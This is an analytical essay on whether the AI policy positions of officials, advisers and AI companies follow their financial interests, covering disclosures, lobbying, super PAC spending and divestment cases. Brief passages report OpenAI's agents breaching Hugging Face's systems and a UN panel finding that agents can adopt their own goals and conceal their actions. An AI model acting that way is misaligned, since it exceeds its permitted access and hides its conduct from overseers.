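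In October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as his new AI czar (NPR, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, 2026). Clayton is a full-time, Senate-confirmed official, so he must file a public financial disclosure form. A researcher who selected people by job title would now have much better records for the White House's AI policy, but might leave out Sacks.

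### The Trump family's investments

The president has to disclose his holdings even though the conflict-of-interest law exempts him. CREW's *As Trump promotes data centers, he holds millions in data center stock* found that at the end of 2025 he owned millions of dollars of stock in companies that own, operate or supply data centers. He also directly holds millions in Nvidia, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Family's Ties to Nvidia Draw Questions and Criticism* (2026). In July 2025, Trump cleared Nvidia to sell chips to China.

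If Trump holds $5 million in Nvidia and a decision raises its share price by 5 percent, he gains $250,000. This is little for a man with billions, so his Nvidia shares alone seem a weak motive. His family's businesses could be a stronger one. Democracy Defenders Fund's *The Family Legacy* (2026) lists dozens of ventures, including 1789 Capital, an investment firm that has a stake in Anduril and counts Donald Trump Jr. as a partner. Because Trump Jr. is an adult and holds no office, he files no disclosure form. Researchers have to rely on company announcements instead.

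The most valuable financial interest may be in something other than AI shares. The Revolving Door Project notes that weeks before the Emirates chip deal, the person who controls the country's sovereign wealth fund deposited $2 billion with World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's crypto company. If the company could invest that money at 4 percent and keep the interest, it would earn $80 million a year. The timing does not show that the deposit influenced the deal, since the Emirates and Nvidia both had other reasons to want the deal.

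Cooper (2026), in *Donald Trump bought a bunch of tech stock the same day*, reported that Trump bought technology shares on the day he announced the AI Action Plan. The timing may be a coincidence, because he trades very often. Mollman, in *Trump Discloses Hundreds of Stock Trades, Including Nvidia, SpaceX*, counts 751 transactions in September 2026, or about 36 per trading day. If he traded at a similar rate in July 2025, he would have bought something relevant on almost any day he announced a policy.

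In September he bought Nvidia shares worth up to $380,000. The forms report values in bands, and his two purchases on September 2 totaled between about $150,000 and $350,000. On the same day, Nvidia signed an agreement to buy the AI platform Hugging Face. But he bought the shares weeks before the scandal that led to Huang's resignation, whereas someone with advance warning would have sold.

The White House says that independent financial institutions manage Trump's investments and that neither he nor his family can influence what they buy. If this is true, it largely rebuts the charge that he trades on secret information. But Trump may still favor policies that raise the value of shares he knows he has, a concern that Richard Painter, a former White House ethics lawyer, raised with Mollman. A blind trust would hide his holdings from him, but Trump, unlike his recent predecessors, has not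 set one up, according to a Washington Post report quoted in *Trump's AI-related Investments Pose Possible Conflicts* (Goddard, 2026).

### Cédric O and Mistral

Cédric O was France's minister for digital affairs until May 2022. A year later he became an adviser to Mistral, a new French AI developer, and bought shares in it through his consulting company. According to French press reports, he paid about €176 for shares that were worth around €23 million by December 2023. Investors valued Mistral at roughly €2 billion at the time, so his stake would have been a little over 1 percent. The figure for the purchase price appears to come from company filings, because former ministers don't have to update their public declarations.

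In 2023, European Union negotiators working on the AI Act disagreed over whether to put binding duties on the makers of general-purpose models. O warned that the rules could kill Mistral. He and more than 150 business leaders signed an open letter against them, and he sat on a committee that advised the French government on generative AI. That November, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for these models.

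If strict rules would have cut Mistral's value by a tenth, O stood to lose about €2 million at the December valuation. His expected gain from avoiding such rules is clearer than Sacks's from any of his AI holdings, because O had a large stake in one small company and the proposed duties applied directly to its main product. His position also fits the prediction for an open-weight developer.

O has denied a conflict of interest and says he followed the conditions set by France's transparency authority, which had barred him from lobbying his former government colleagues for three years. Sitting on an advisory committee is not quite lobbying, so he may have influenced the government without breaking those conditions. But nobody has shown that he changed France's position. Officials who wanted a French competitor to American companies had their own reasons to protect Mistral, and Germany and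 Italy took the same position as France.

Comparing his views in 2023 with those he held as a minister, before he owned the shares, may not show whether the shares influenced him. He left office six months before the release of ChatGPT and could reasonably have changed his mind about general-purpose models in between, as many people did.

### Dan Hendrycks and the divestment test

Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group in San Francisco. In 2024 its lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and hire outside auditors. Hendrycks had co-founded Gray Swan AI, a company that tests AI systems for security flaws. Critics pointed out that a law requiring audits could bring Gray Swan customers.

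The bill would have covered only a handful of developers, because few were large enough. If six of them had each spent $1 million a year on audits and Gray Swan had won a fifth of the work, it would have earned $1.2 million a year in revenue. These figures are invented, but they suggest that the bill would have brought the start-up a useful but modest amount of business.

Hendrycks responded in July 2024 by giving up his shares. He said he would keep advising the company without pay, and challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to sell their own stakes. He continued to support the bill until the governor vetoed it that September.

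His case suggests a divestment test. If a person takes a position only because of a holding, they should lose interest in the position once the holding is gone. Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that money or belief was Hendrycks's main reason for supporting the bill. Suppose also that someone moved by belief would give up the shares 40 percent of the time and then keep supporting the bill 95 percent of the time. Someone moved by money would give them up 10 percent of the time, and might still keep supporting the bill 60 percent of the time to avoid looking like a hypocrite. The probability that belief was the main reason is then:

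(0.40 × 0.95) / (0.40 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.60) = 0.86

The answer would be 80 percent if we counted only the fact that he gave up the shares, and 61 percent if we counted only his continued support. With these made-up numbers, giving up the shares is much better evidence than his continued support.

This conclusion depends on what the shares were worth. If they were worth little, even someone who cared about money might readily have given them up to win a public argument. Gray Swan had just launched, and Hendrycks did not publish a value for his stake. Like the students in the bargaining experiments, he could also have sincerely formed a biased view while he held the shares, and kept it after giving them up.

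He also kept other interests in the subject, including his job, his reputation and his position at a nonprofit that raises money from donors worried about AI. A politician who sells her oil shares and then votes for a pipeline passes the same test, but we learn little about her motives if her brother works for the pipeline company.

The order of events is better evidence in Hendrycks's favor. He had published research on AI safety for years, and in 2023 his center organized a public statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Gray Swan launched the following year. His beliefs about AI probably led him both to start the company and to back the bill. The shares therefore probably didn't create his position, though they could have made him more confident of it.

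Sacks should get the same credit as Hendrycks for selling. He kept supporting light regulation after selling stakes in Meta, Amazon and xAI, which is some evidence that those stakes weren't his reason for supporting it. The evidence is weaker than it is for Hendrycks, who gave up the one holding his critics had identified, because Sacks kept hundreds of other technology investments that could benefit from the same policies.

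### The UN's scientific panel

The United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 to assess the evidence on AI for governments. Its 40 members come from all regions and must disclose potential conflicts of interest. The panel can't make rules, so its influence depends on whether governments trust it. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that such bodies lose authority if they fail to balance scientific credibility and political legitimacy.

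*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged conflicts of interest. The panel's financial interest is less direct than Sacks's or O's. A panel member whose research depends on a donor has a reason to keep that donor happy, but that is different from owning shares in a company the donor once financed.

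It is also unclear which findings would help the donors. Four days before Ahmed's article, the panel released a brief on an incident in which OpenAI's agents had breached Hugging Face's systems. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announces the findings, including that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. Members trying to protect an investment in OpenAI would be unlikely to publish this.

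An investor in Anthropic might enjoy seeing a competitor embarrassed, and donors who fund work on AI risk may like to read that the risk is large. But if an alarming brief counts as evidence of bias towards the donors, and a reassuring one would have counted as evidence of bias towards the companies, then the ties can't be used to predict what the panel will find.

The drug studies suggest that it would be better to compare members who have ties with members who don't. This would require a record of each member's judgment, such as separate estimates of a risk made before the group discusses it. The panel published a joint brief, so its members' individual views are harder for outsiders to determine than those of the delegates at Philadelphia, where the record at least shows how each state voted.

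### Grants, future jobs and reputation

Disclosure forms work best for assets people can sell, but a grant or salary can matter more. An adviser who earns $150,000 a year and expects to stay ten years has $1.5 million at stake, far more than most of the drug panelists had in the companies whose products they judged. American forms list a person's employer but usually not the donors who pay for the employer's work.

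Readers can treat industry-funded and safety-funded advisers fairly by asking what each would lose by changing position. Suppose one adviser gets $200,000 a year from a developer that opposes audits, and another gets the same amount from a foundation that favors them. If each would lose the money by switching sides, they have the same financial interest in not switching, and readers should be equally careful with both, even though the foundation doesn't seek a profit. If the foundation would keep paying whatever its adviser concluded, the grant is a weaker reason for doubt, and the same is true of a company research fund that pays on those terms.

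Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz are among the largest donors to AI safety work, and both were early investors in Anthropic. Someone whose salary they fund could have an indirect financial link to the company without owning shares. But a researcher couldn't use that link to predict which rules the person would favor, because the donors might care more about safety than about their investment, and strict rules could raise or lower Anthropic's value.

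Future jobs are harder to observe because officials may hope for one long before anyone makes an offer. US conflict-of-interest rules cover a prospective employer only once an official has begun negotiating or has reached an arrangement with it. *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Krishnan, who helped shape the AI Action Plan, was leaving to start an outside institution on AI policy. His role in writing the plan will presumably help him raise money for the institution, but that does not show he had it in mind when he worked on the plan.

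Watchdogs try to fill this gap with revolving-door trackers, which list people who move between government and industry. *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (Beaty, 2026) covers Democrats, so the group that profiled Sacks looks at both parties. These lists are useful, but they leave out officials who never joined the industry. If 50 former officials took AI jobs after favoring light rules, we would still need to know how many of their colleagues favored the same rules without joining the industry. Companies may also hire former officials because those officials already agree with them.

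Reputation can be worth money too. The New York Times estimated that ticket revenue for the annual conference of Sacks's podcast, *All-In*, rose from about $15 million to $21 million while he worked at the White House. Hoffman said that Sacks gave up AI and crypto-related revenue such as sponsorships but could share in ticket sales. The podcast was already popular, so his government job may explain only part of the increase. An academic or a campaigner might have a similar stake in invitations, book sales or avoiding the embarrassment of having been wrong in public for a decade, and cannot divest from it.

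### Studying only those who must disclose

Researchers tend to study the people whose records they can get. This biases the results against members of Congress and full-time officials, since journalists can search their portfolios in an afternoon. A lobbyist who drafts an amendment, a professor who advises a bill's sponsor or a foundation employee who suggests a threshold may have just as much influence and never file a financial disclosure, so finding no conflicts among them is not evidence that they have none.

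People can also choose jobs with lighter ethics requirements. Warren's letter to the ethics office cites reports that Sacks's role shrank because he did not want to leave Craft or take a full-time post that needed Senate confirmation. If people with the most to hide, or the most to lose by selling their assets, take part-time and outside roles, the best records will cover the people with the smallest conflicts.

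Suppose that 100 people shaped a rule, 40 of them had to disclose their assets, and 20 of those 40 held a stake in AI. The share of all 100 who had a stake could be anywhere from 20 percent, if none of the other 60 had one, to 80 percent, if all of them did, so a researcher can't assume it is half. A researcher can narrow this range by listing everyone involved before looking for holdings, then asking those without public forms to disclose voluntarily. Those who refuse should stay on the list as unknown.

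## Whether AI developers' positions follow their commercial interests

AI companies such as Nvidia advertise what they sell and publish what they want from governments, so their interests and positions are easier to compare than those of officials and advisers. But the results are often ambiguous, because a company protecting its profits and a company whose founders think AI is dangerous may ask for the same rule.

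### Six companies on six rules

The table covers five companies and Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that backs many AI start-ups and owns shares in OpenAI. SB 53 is a 2025 California law that makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act is similar. The words in brackets compare each position with what economic theory predicts for that type of company. "Either way" means that theory could explain the opposite position just as well. A dash marks a cell without a direct statement from the company.

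| Company | Federal preemption | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Licensing | Chip export controls | Limits on open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | For, alongside a federal safety law (fits) | For (either way) | For (either way) | Against in June 2026 (does not fit), closer to for by September (fits) | For, with easier sales to allies (fits) | Against (does not fit) |
| Anthropic | Against broad preemption (does not fit) | For (either way) | For (either way) | For (fits) | For (fits) | Against a ban, for compulsory testing (either way) |
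| Google | For (fits) | – | – | – | Critical (either way) | Against (either way) |
| Meta | – | For (either way) | – | – | – | Against (fits) |
| Nvidia | For (fits) | – | – | – | Against (fits) | Against (fits) |
| Andreessen Horowitz | For (fits) | Against (does not fit) | – | – | – | Against (fits) |

In its June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) backs both state laws and a similar one in Illinois. It wants federal law to displace state laws on the same risks once Congress passes a comprehensive framework. Anthropic's positions come mostly from its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic helped pass all three state laws. He also asks for tighter chip controls and for a government power to block unsafe models, based on how the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft.

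In a March 2025 submission to the White House, Google asked for federal preemption of state AI laws and complained that the chip rules burdened American cloud companies. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the chip controls a failure that May and later warned that separate state rules would bring the industry to a halt. When SB 53 became law, Meta called it a positive step, while Andreessen Horowitz objected that it regulated how companies develop AI. In Andreessen Horowitz's *Who Regulates AI?*, the firm's head of AI policy says it supported the proposed moratorium on state AI laws.

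The theory makes a clear prediction for 14 of the filled cells, leaving out OpenAI's two answers on licensing, and is right in 11 of them. Always guessing that a company wants fewer government restrictions would have been right in 10 of the same 14. The theory does better on Anthropic's support for licensing and on both developers' support for chip controls. The simpler rule does better on OpenAI's opposition to limits on open weights and on Andreessen Horowitz's opposition to SB 53, a law that spares most start-ups. With so few cells, a difference of one is not meaningful. The test also isn't blind, because anyone who applies the theory in 2026 already knows roughly what these companies want.

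The two state laws are hard to score because they require so little. A developer that already publishes a safety plan pays almost nothing extra to comply, and it may welcome a mild law as protection against a harsher one. The timing of a developer's support therefore matters more than the support itself. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 while legislators could still have dropped it. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) instead asked California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. It listed SB 53 among the laws it supports after the law had passed, when opposition could no longer have stopped it.

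### The open-weights letter

In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that nearly matched the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered banning Chinese open models. On July 24, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter with 25 signatories, urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on them.

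Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* reported that none of the signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. This is slightly overstated, because Microsoft signed and sells OpenAI's models through its cloud. Otherwise the list is what commercial interests would predict: a chip maker, publishers of open models, start-up investors, and companies that build products on other people's models. The three large closed developers had not signed.

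The pattern lasted about two days. Google and OpenAI signed that weekend, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (Axios, 2026). Willison (2026) reported in *Open letters about AI development* that the letter had 235 signatories by August 2. Google publishes open models as well as closed ones, so its signature is easy to explain. OpenAI's signature is harder to explain, since nearly all its income comes from closed models, which Kimi K3 threatened to undercut.

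Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, argues that everyone in this debate had a business reason for their view. Nvidia sells more chips if more people run their own models. Replit, which builds coding tools on other companies' models, gets cheaper models to build on. She suggests that OpenAI may have feared a government that decides which models companies can offer. That is plausible, but it explains OpenAI's position after the fact, and a business reason would have been even easier to find if OpenAI had demanded a ban. OpenAI may also have signed because signing was easy and Anthropic was getting a lot of bad publicity for refusing.

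Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive wrote on the company's website that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He conceded that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but wrote that this "has never been my goal." He asked for chip controls, a crackdown on large-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of a more capable one), and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

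All three measures would slow down Anthropic's cheapest competitors. Testing before release would burden open-weight developers most, because they can't recall a model if a problem appears later. But Amodei welcomed proposals that would exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities, and someone worried about biological weapons would want the same tests. We would expect his position from a company that wanted protection from competitors and knew not to ask for a ban, but also from one that sincerely believed what it said.

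### OpenAI and Anthropic compared

OpenAI and Anthropic are useful to compare because their commercial interests are similar. Both make most of their money from closed frontier models, and both were preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026. If selling closed models determined which AI rules a company supports, the two would support the same rules.

Anthropic and OpenAI both now support compulsory outside audits, though theory predicts that neither would. They disagree on preemption. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that a federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. He adds that obeying it should not protect companies from lawsuits. OpenAI had asked for nearly the reverse in March 2025. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that it proposed "liability protections including preemption" of state rules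 on frontier model security for companies that voluntarily let the federal government review their models.

The best evidence in Anthropic's favor is that its positions on audits, liability and preemption are the opposite of what theory predicts for a large developer that cares only about profit.

Anthropic and OpenAI also differ in how much they talk about risk and regulation. A Financial Times count reported in Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) found that about five in every 1,000 words from Anthropic or Amodei in 2026 related to risk, regulation or restrictions. The figure for OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, was 0.6. Shared commercial interests can't explain this eightfold difference, but different market positions might, because a reputation for caution could be worth money to Anthropic. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the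 Frontier, Part 2* that many of Anthropic's recruits chose the company for its responsible practices.

### Spending on the 2026 elections

Political donations are better evidence of a position than press releases, because they cost money. Super PACs are American political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest super PAC network concerned with AI, Leading the Future, opposes state regulation of AI development. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave or pledged $50 million to it, and Andreessen Horowitz was the other main backer. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a network that supports stricter rules. Meta, which complained about inconsistent state rules, committed about $65 million to its own groups for state elections.

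| Network | Main known backers | What it wants |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Greg Brockman, Andreessen Horowitz | Light national rules in place of state laws |
| Public First | Anthropic | Stronger safety rules |
| Meta's groups | Meta | State legislators friendly to AI companies |

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) used campaign finance records to track spending by Leading the Future and Public First. According to the summary of Sledge's figures in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the two groups spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million (42 percent) supporting or opposing a single candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, was running for Congress and lost in June.

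That same month, OpenAI listed the RAISE Act among the laws it supports, while its president was helping to pay for a campaign against the law's author. The donations were Brockman's own, and he may disagree with his company. But a researcher would classify OpenAI as a supporter of the law based on its statements and as an opponent based on its president's donations. I would give the donations more weight in predicting how hard OpenAI would fight for the RAISE Act in Congress.

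The networks were more cautious in the general election. By October 26, Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on it and still had $34 million. Only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future had also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, which a watchdog says breaks disclosure rules. If the watchdog is right, public records do not fully show who benefited from this money.

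Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost in November. Public First, which had an obvious interest in saying so, called this "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, puts combined spending by crypto and AI groups at $250 million. Crypto accounted for about $170 million, which leaves roughly $80 million for AI. The groups' candidates won all the safe races, but most of the money the groups spent on competitive races went to candidates who lost.

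These results don't establish that voters rejected the industry's position. Democrats did well nationally, so Republicans with no AI money lost seats too. We also can't infer the donors' motives from the sums they gave. Anthropic's $20 million equaled about three hours of revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026, when it took in $16.8 billion. It could easily afford that much either to get a friendlier Congress or to act on its principles.

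### OpenAI and licensing

In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to revoke those licenses. OpenAI's commercial interests can explain this well, since the company led the field, had few serious competitors and stood to gain if new ones needed permission. Two years later, he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

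By then OpenAI wanted the federal government to protect it from the states. Its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that companies working with Washington should not "have to go through the state stuff". When Congress failed to pass preemption, OpenAI turned to the states. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) calls this "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws until they add up to a national standard. He warns against "policy creep" and a patchwork of rules. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* describes the strategy as lobbying for safety laws that "the industry can live with".

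State laws that match one another would give OpenAI much of what it wanted from preemption, so its change of position looks mostly tactical. But the laws it accepted became stricter. The Illinois law adds mandatory outside audits, and Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who has often criticized OpenAI, told Politico that he was pleasantly surprised by the company's support.

*Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Altman was still urging lawmakers to reject pre-release approvals and fund government testing instead. Three months later OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory rules, including testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and "pre-deployment evaluation gates" (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Such a gate is a lot like a license, though much depends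 on who decides whether a model passes. On the day of OpenAI's request, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, promised to keep supporting state bills until Congress acted. OpenAI backed four in California, including one on standards for AI auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*.

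One explanation is that the alternative to an official test before release had become worse. In June the government effectively forced two of Anthropic's models off the market, and Brockman told Forlini that OpenAI had to work "very closely with the government" before releasing its own next model. If an official test delayed every release by two weeks, while informal pressure delayed one release in five by thirteen weeks, the average delay under the informal system would be longer, at 2.6 weeks, and harder to plan for. With these invented figures, a developer that cared only about money would oppose the test when there was no informal pressure and support it once there was, even though its goal had not changed.

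The other explanation is that OpenAI's leaders became more worried. In July the company confirmed that its own agents had breached Hugging Face's systems. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September the company's chief scientist argued that no developer should keep scaling up at maximum speed. The two explanations are hard to separate because the Hugging Face incident gave OpenAI a new reason to fear its models and, in the same week, made harsh regulation more likely, which gave the company a new reason to get ahead of Congress.

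In late November, Altman and Brockman went further and proposed that developers agree on limits to how much smarter than people AI can get, with safeguards before each increase (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). By then, Brockman had publicly supported limits on superintelligence and was also known to be a major donor to the campaign against state AI rules. These positions can be consistent, since a person can want a single strong national or international rule and no state rules. But Brockman had already made the donations, whereas no one has yet had to follow the limits.

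### Anthropic's calls for a slowdown

Anthropic moved in the same direction but started from a stricter position. It supported transparency laws in 2025 and a power to block unsafe models in June 2026. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) called on the whole industry to slow down. Amodei wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He changed his mind because AI was speeding up its own development and because the Hugging Face incident suggested what a more capable group of agents might do.

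Under his plan, developers would first give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Developers in democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards and the pace of progress. Finally, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Its prospectus likewise describes pacing as something the whole industry must do.

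This division matters because a developer loses much less business in a slowdown that binds everyone than in one it undertakes alone. If all developers stop for six weeks, none of them loses customers to a newer model. Critics can reasonably say that Anthropic volunteered for the part that would cost it little money and asked the government to impose the rest on its competitors. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, writes that "frontier" is a word that "functions like a moat". But a developer that sincerely wanted a slowdown would also want it to cover everyone, because stopping alone would let others build the dangerous models first.

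It isn't obvious that a slowdown would help Anthropic. A leader might want one to preserve its lead, and a company that has fallen behind might want one to catch up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, writes that Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, just when Amodei published his essay. Critics who say the company wants time to catch up could have said in the spring, when it was ahead, that it wanted to protect its lead. Because commercial interest could explain support for a slowdown in either case, it doesn't help us decide whether the motive is money or belief.

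The steps Anthropic took alone are better evidence. On November 30 Amodei said the company would put off training its next model from November to January. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that it would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build later ones. The training delay will last at least six weeks. If the new model would have raised revenue by a tenth, and revenue otherwise stayed at its third-quarter level, a six-week delay would cost about $800 million, a significant sum even for Anthropic. But Amodei said the time was mainly for improving security and alignment. A careful company might have had to do that work anyway, so part of the cost may have been unavoidable.

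Some people who share Amodei's fears think he asks for too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that developers should pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international deal. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, chiefly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Still, his position becomes less strict at about the point where it would threaten Anthropic's business. Like the students in the bargaining experiments, he may sincerely believe the position that serves his interests.

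### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, made the best-known accusation in October 2025, when he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a rush of state laws that he said were damaging start-ups. During the dispute over the open-weights letter, he and others accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to defend its business. In September 2026 he described the alarm over AI as a political ploy by major players (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Sacks has invested in hundreds of technology companies that might prefer lighter rules, but his investments don't make his accusations false.

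He has a case on licensing, because Anthropic wants a power to block frontier models, and that kind of rule can keep out new competitors. He has less of a case on the state laws, because SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on large developers, including Anthropic. Anthropic's positions on audits, liability and preemption also seem hard to explain as a pursuit of profit.

Anthropic's defenders reply that its positions have seriously harmed it. In June 2026, after Anthropic disputed how serious a security flaw was, the government imposed export controls that took two of its models offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Some technologists blamed Anthropic's own warnings for the order. Sacks himself gave another example when he wrote that AI executives' frightening predictions had destroyed public trust and led to a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders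 that would give the government half of each big AI company. Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*, quotes him as saying he could "almost support" the bill for that reason.

Anthropic's safety warnings may have been a strategy for capturing regulators that failed. To judge whether they were, we should consider the harm to the company that its leaders could foresee when they spoke. Few people in 2025 would have predicted that safety warnings would lead to an export order against the company that issued them.

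Ma reports that both Altman and Amodei withdrew their earlier predictions of an AI jobs apocalypse as they prepared to sell shares to the public. The timing is consistent with a commercial motive, since investors and voters dislike such predictions. Amodei's retreat was only partial, as his June essay still gives "a decent possibility" to significant and enduring job losses. He may also have changed his mind because of new evidence.

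### The Pentagon dispute as a test

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon blacklisted the company in February and designated it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for companies whose products might endanger national security. A California court ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation, but a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation in September, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

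Regulatory capture can't explain the refusal, because turning away a customer does not raise a competitor's costs, and OpenAI and Google were free to take the work. On this point, the refusal is clearer evidence than a company's position on any bill, since a company can always hope that the rule will hurt its competitors more.

It is harder to estimate how much Anthropic gave up. Its 2025 Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, little more than 1 percent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The designation could cost far more if military contractors also have to stop using Claude. But the dispute also brought Anthropic much favorable publicity among people who dislike surveillance. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in May, three months after the blacklisting, which suggests they did not expect crippling losses. Nobody can know whether the valuation would have been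 higher without the dispute.

The dispute also concerns a different belief. A company could sincerely oppose autonomous weapons and still exaggerate the danger of a competitor's open models. The dispute is some evidence that Anthropic's leaders will sometimes put a principle before revenue, which Amodei says they have done "at many points", but it is weak evidence that they did so when they asked for licensing. Mowshowitz, who follows the company closely and shares many of its worries, thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, and sometimes doesn't.

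### Belief as a common cause

The people who run AI companies acquired their shares by founding or joining these companies, which they did because they already thought AI would be enormously important. The same belief shapes their views on regulation.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 engineers think AI could be catastrophic. Half of them join a developer known for safety, as do a tenth of the other 800. All 180 receive shares in the developer, and 100 of them, or 56 percent, are worried about catastrophe. Of the 820 who work elsewhere, 12 percent are worried. If every worried engineer supports strict rules and nobody else does, the shareholders will be more than four times as likely as the others to support them. The shares have changed nobody's mind, but someone who had only a list of shareholders and a list of positions would conclude that the shares explained the positions.

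Beliefs and financial interests can also coincide among opponents of regulation. An investor who expects AI to cure diseases and double economic growth will buy shares in AI companies and also resent rules that might delay the benefits. When Andreessen Horowitz opposes state laws, its position fits both its investments and its optimism, just as Anthropic's position on licensing fits both its commercial interests and its fears.

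Dates help a little in judging whether interests shaped a position. Amodei says he became involved in work on AI's risks in 2016, about five years before he co-founded Anthropic, and he published research on the subject that year. His general concern therefore can't have come from owning shares in the company. But he reached his views on licensing and pacing after he owned a large stake, and an early belief in danger is compatible with several policies. Two people who agreed about the danger in 2016 could now disagree about preemption because one of them has a stake in a developer.

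It would help to find people who hold the same belief but own stock in different companies. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other developers signed a petition asking the US government to help build tools to "deliberately pace" AI development. Willison counted 1,324 signatures by August 2. If the signers wanted only to help their own employers, we would expect them to disagree about which rules to adopt, because a rule that helps one developer usually hurts another. Their agreement is some evidence that they signed out of belief, but it is weaker than it looks, because a slowdown imposed on everyone might protect all existing developers from newcomers, and we know nothing about the thousands of colleagues who did not sign.

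A founder may also want wealth for reasons other than personal comfort. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of theirs. If they keep this promise, they have less personal reason to care about the share price, but they could still want it to rise so that they can give more to causes they believe in. A founder's sincere beliefs may therefore give him a strong financial motive.

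### Staff who gave up equity to speak

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on AI governance at OpenAI and left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as its models became more capable. OpenAI's exit papers required him to promise never to criticize the company, and he refused even though he stood to lose his vested shares. The shares were worth about $1.7 million, which he estimated was 85 percent of his family's net worth.

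Kokotajlo's case is a better test than that of Dan Hendrycks, who gave up shares in a new company without publishing their value. We know roughly what Kokotajlo's shares were worth, and they were most of what he had. They also gave him a reason to keep quiet about OpenAI's faults, so they can't explain his decision to talk about them. He went on to lead the AI Futures Project, where Lifland now argues for a pause. That job gives him an interest in people taking AI risk seriously, but he didn't have that interest when he turned down the money.

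We can't infer the motives of the people who stayed from his case. An employee who signs the papers might be protecting his shares, or he might think that OpenAI is doing a good job. Only the few who refuse reveal their motives, and they probably have the firmest beliefs. If five of 100 departing employees refused to sign, we would know that belief outweighed money for those five, but we wouldn't know why the other 95 signed.

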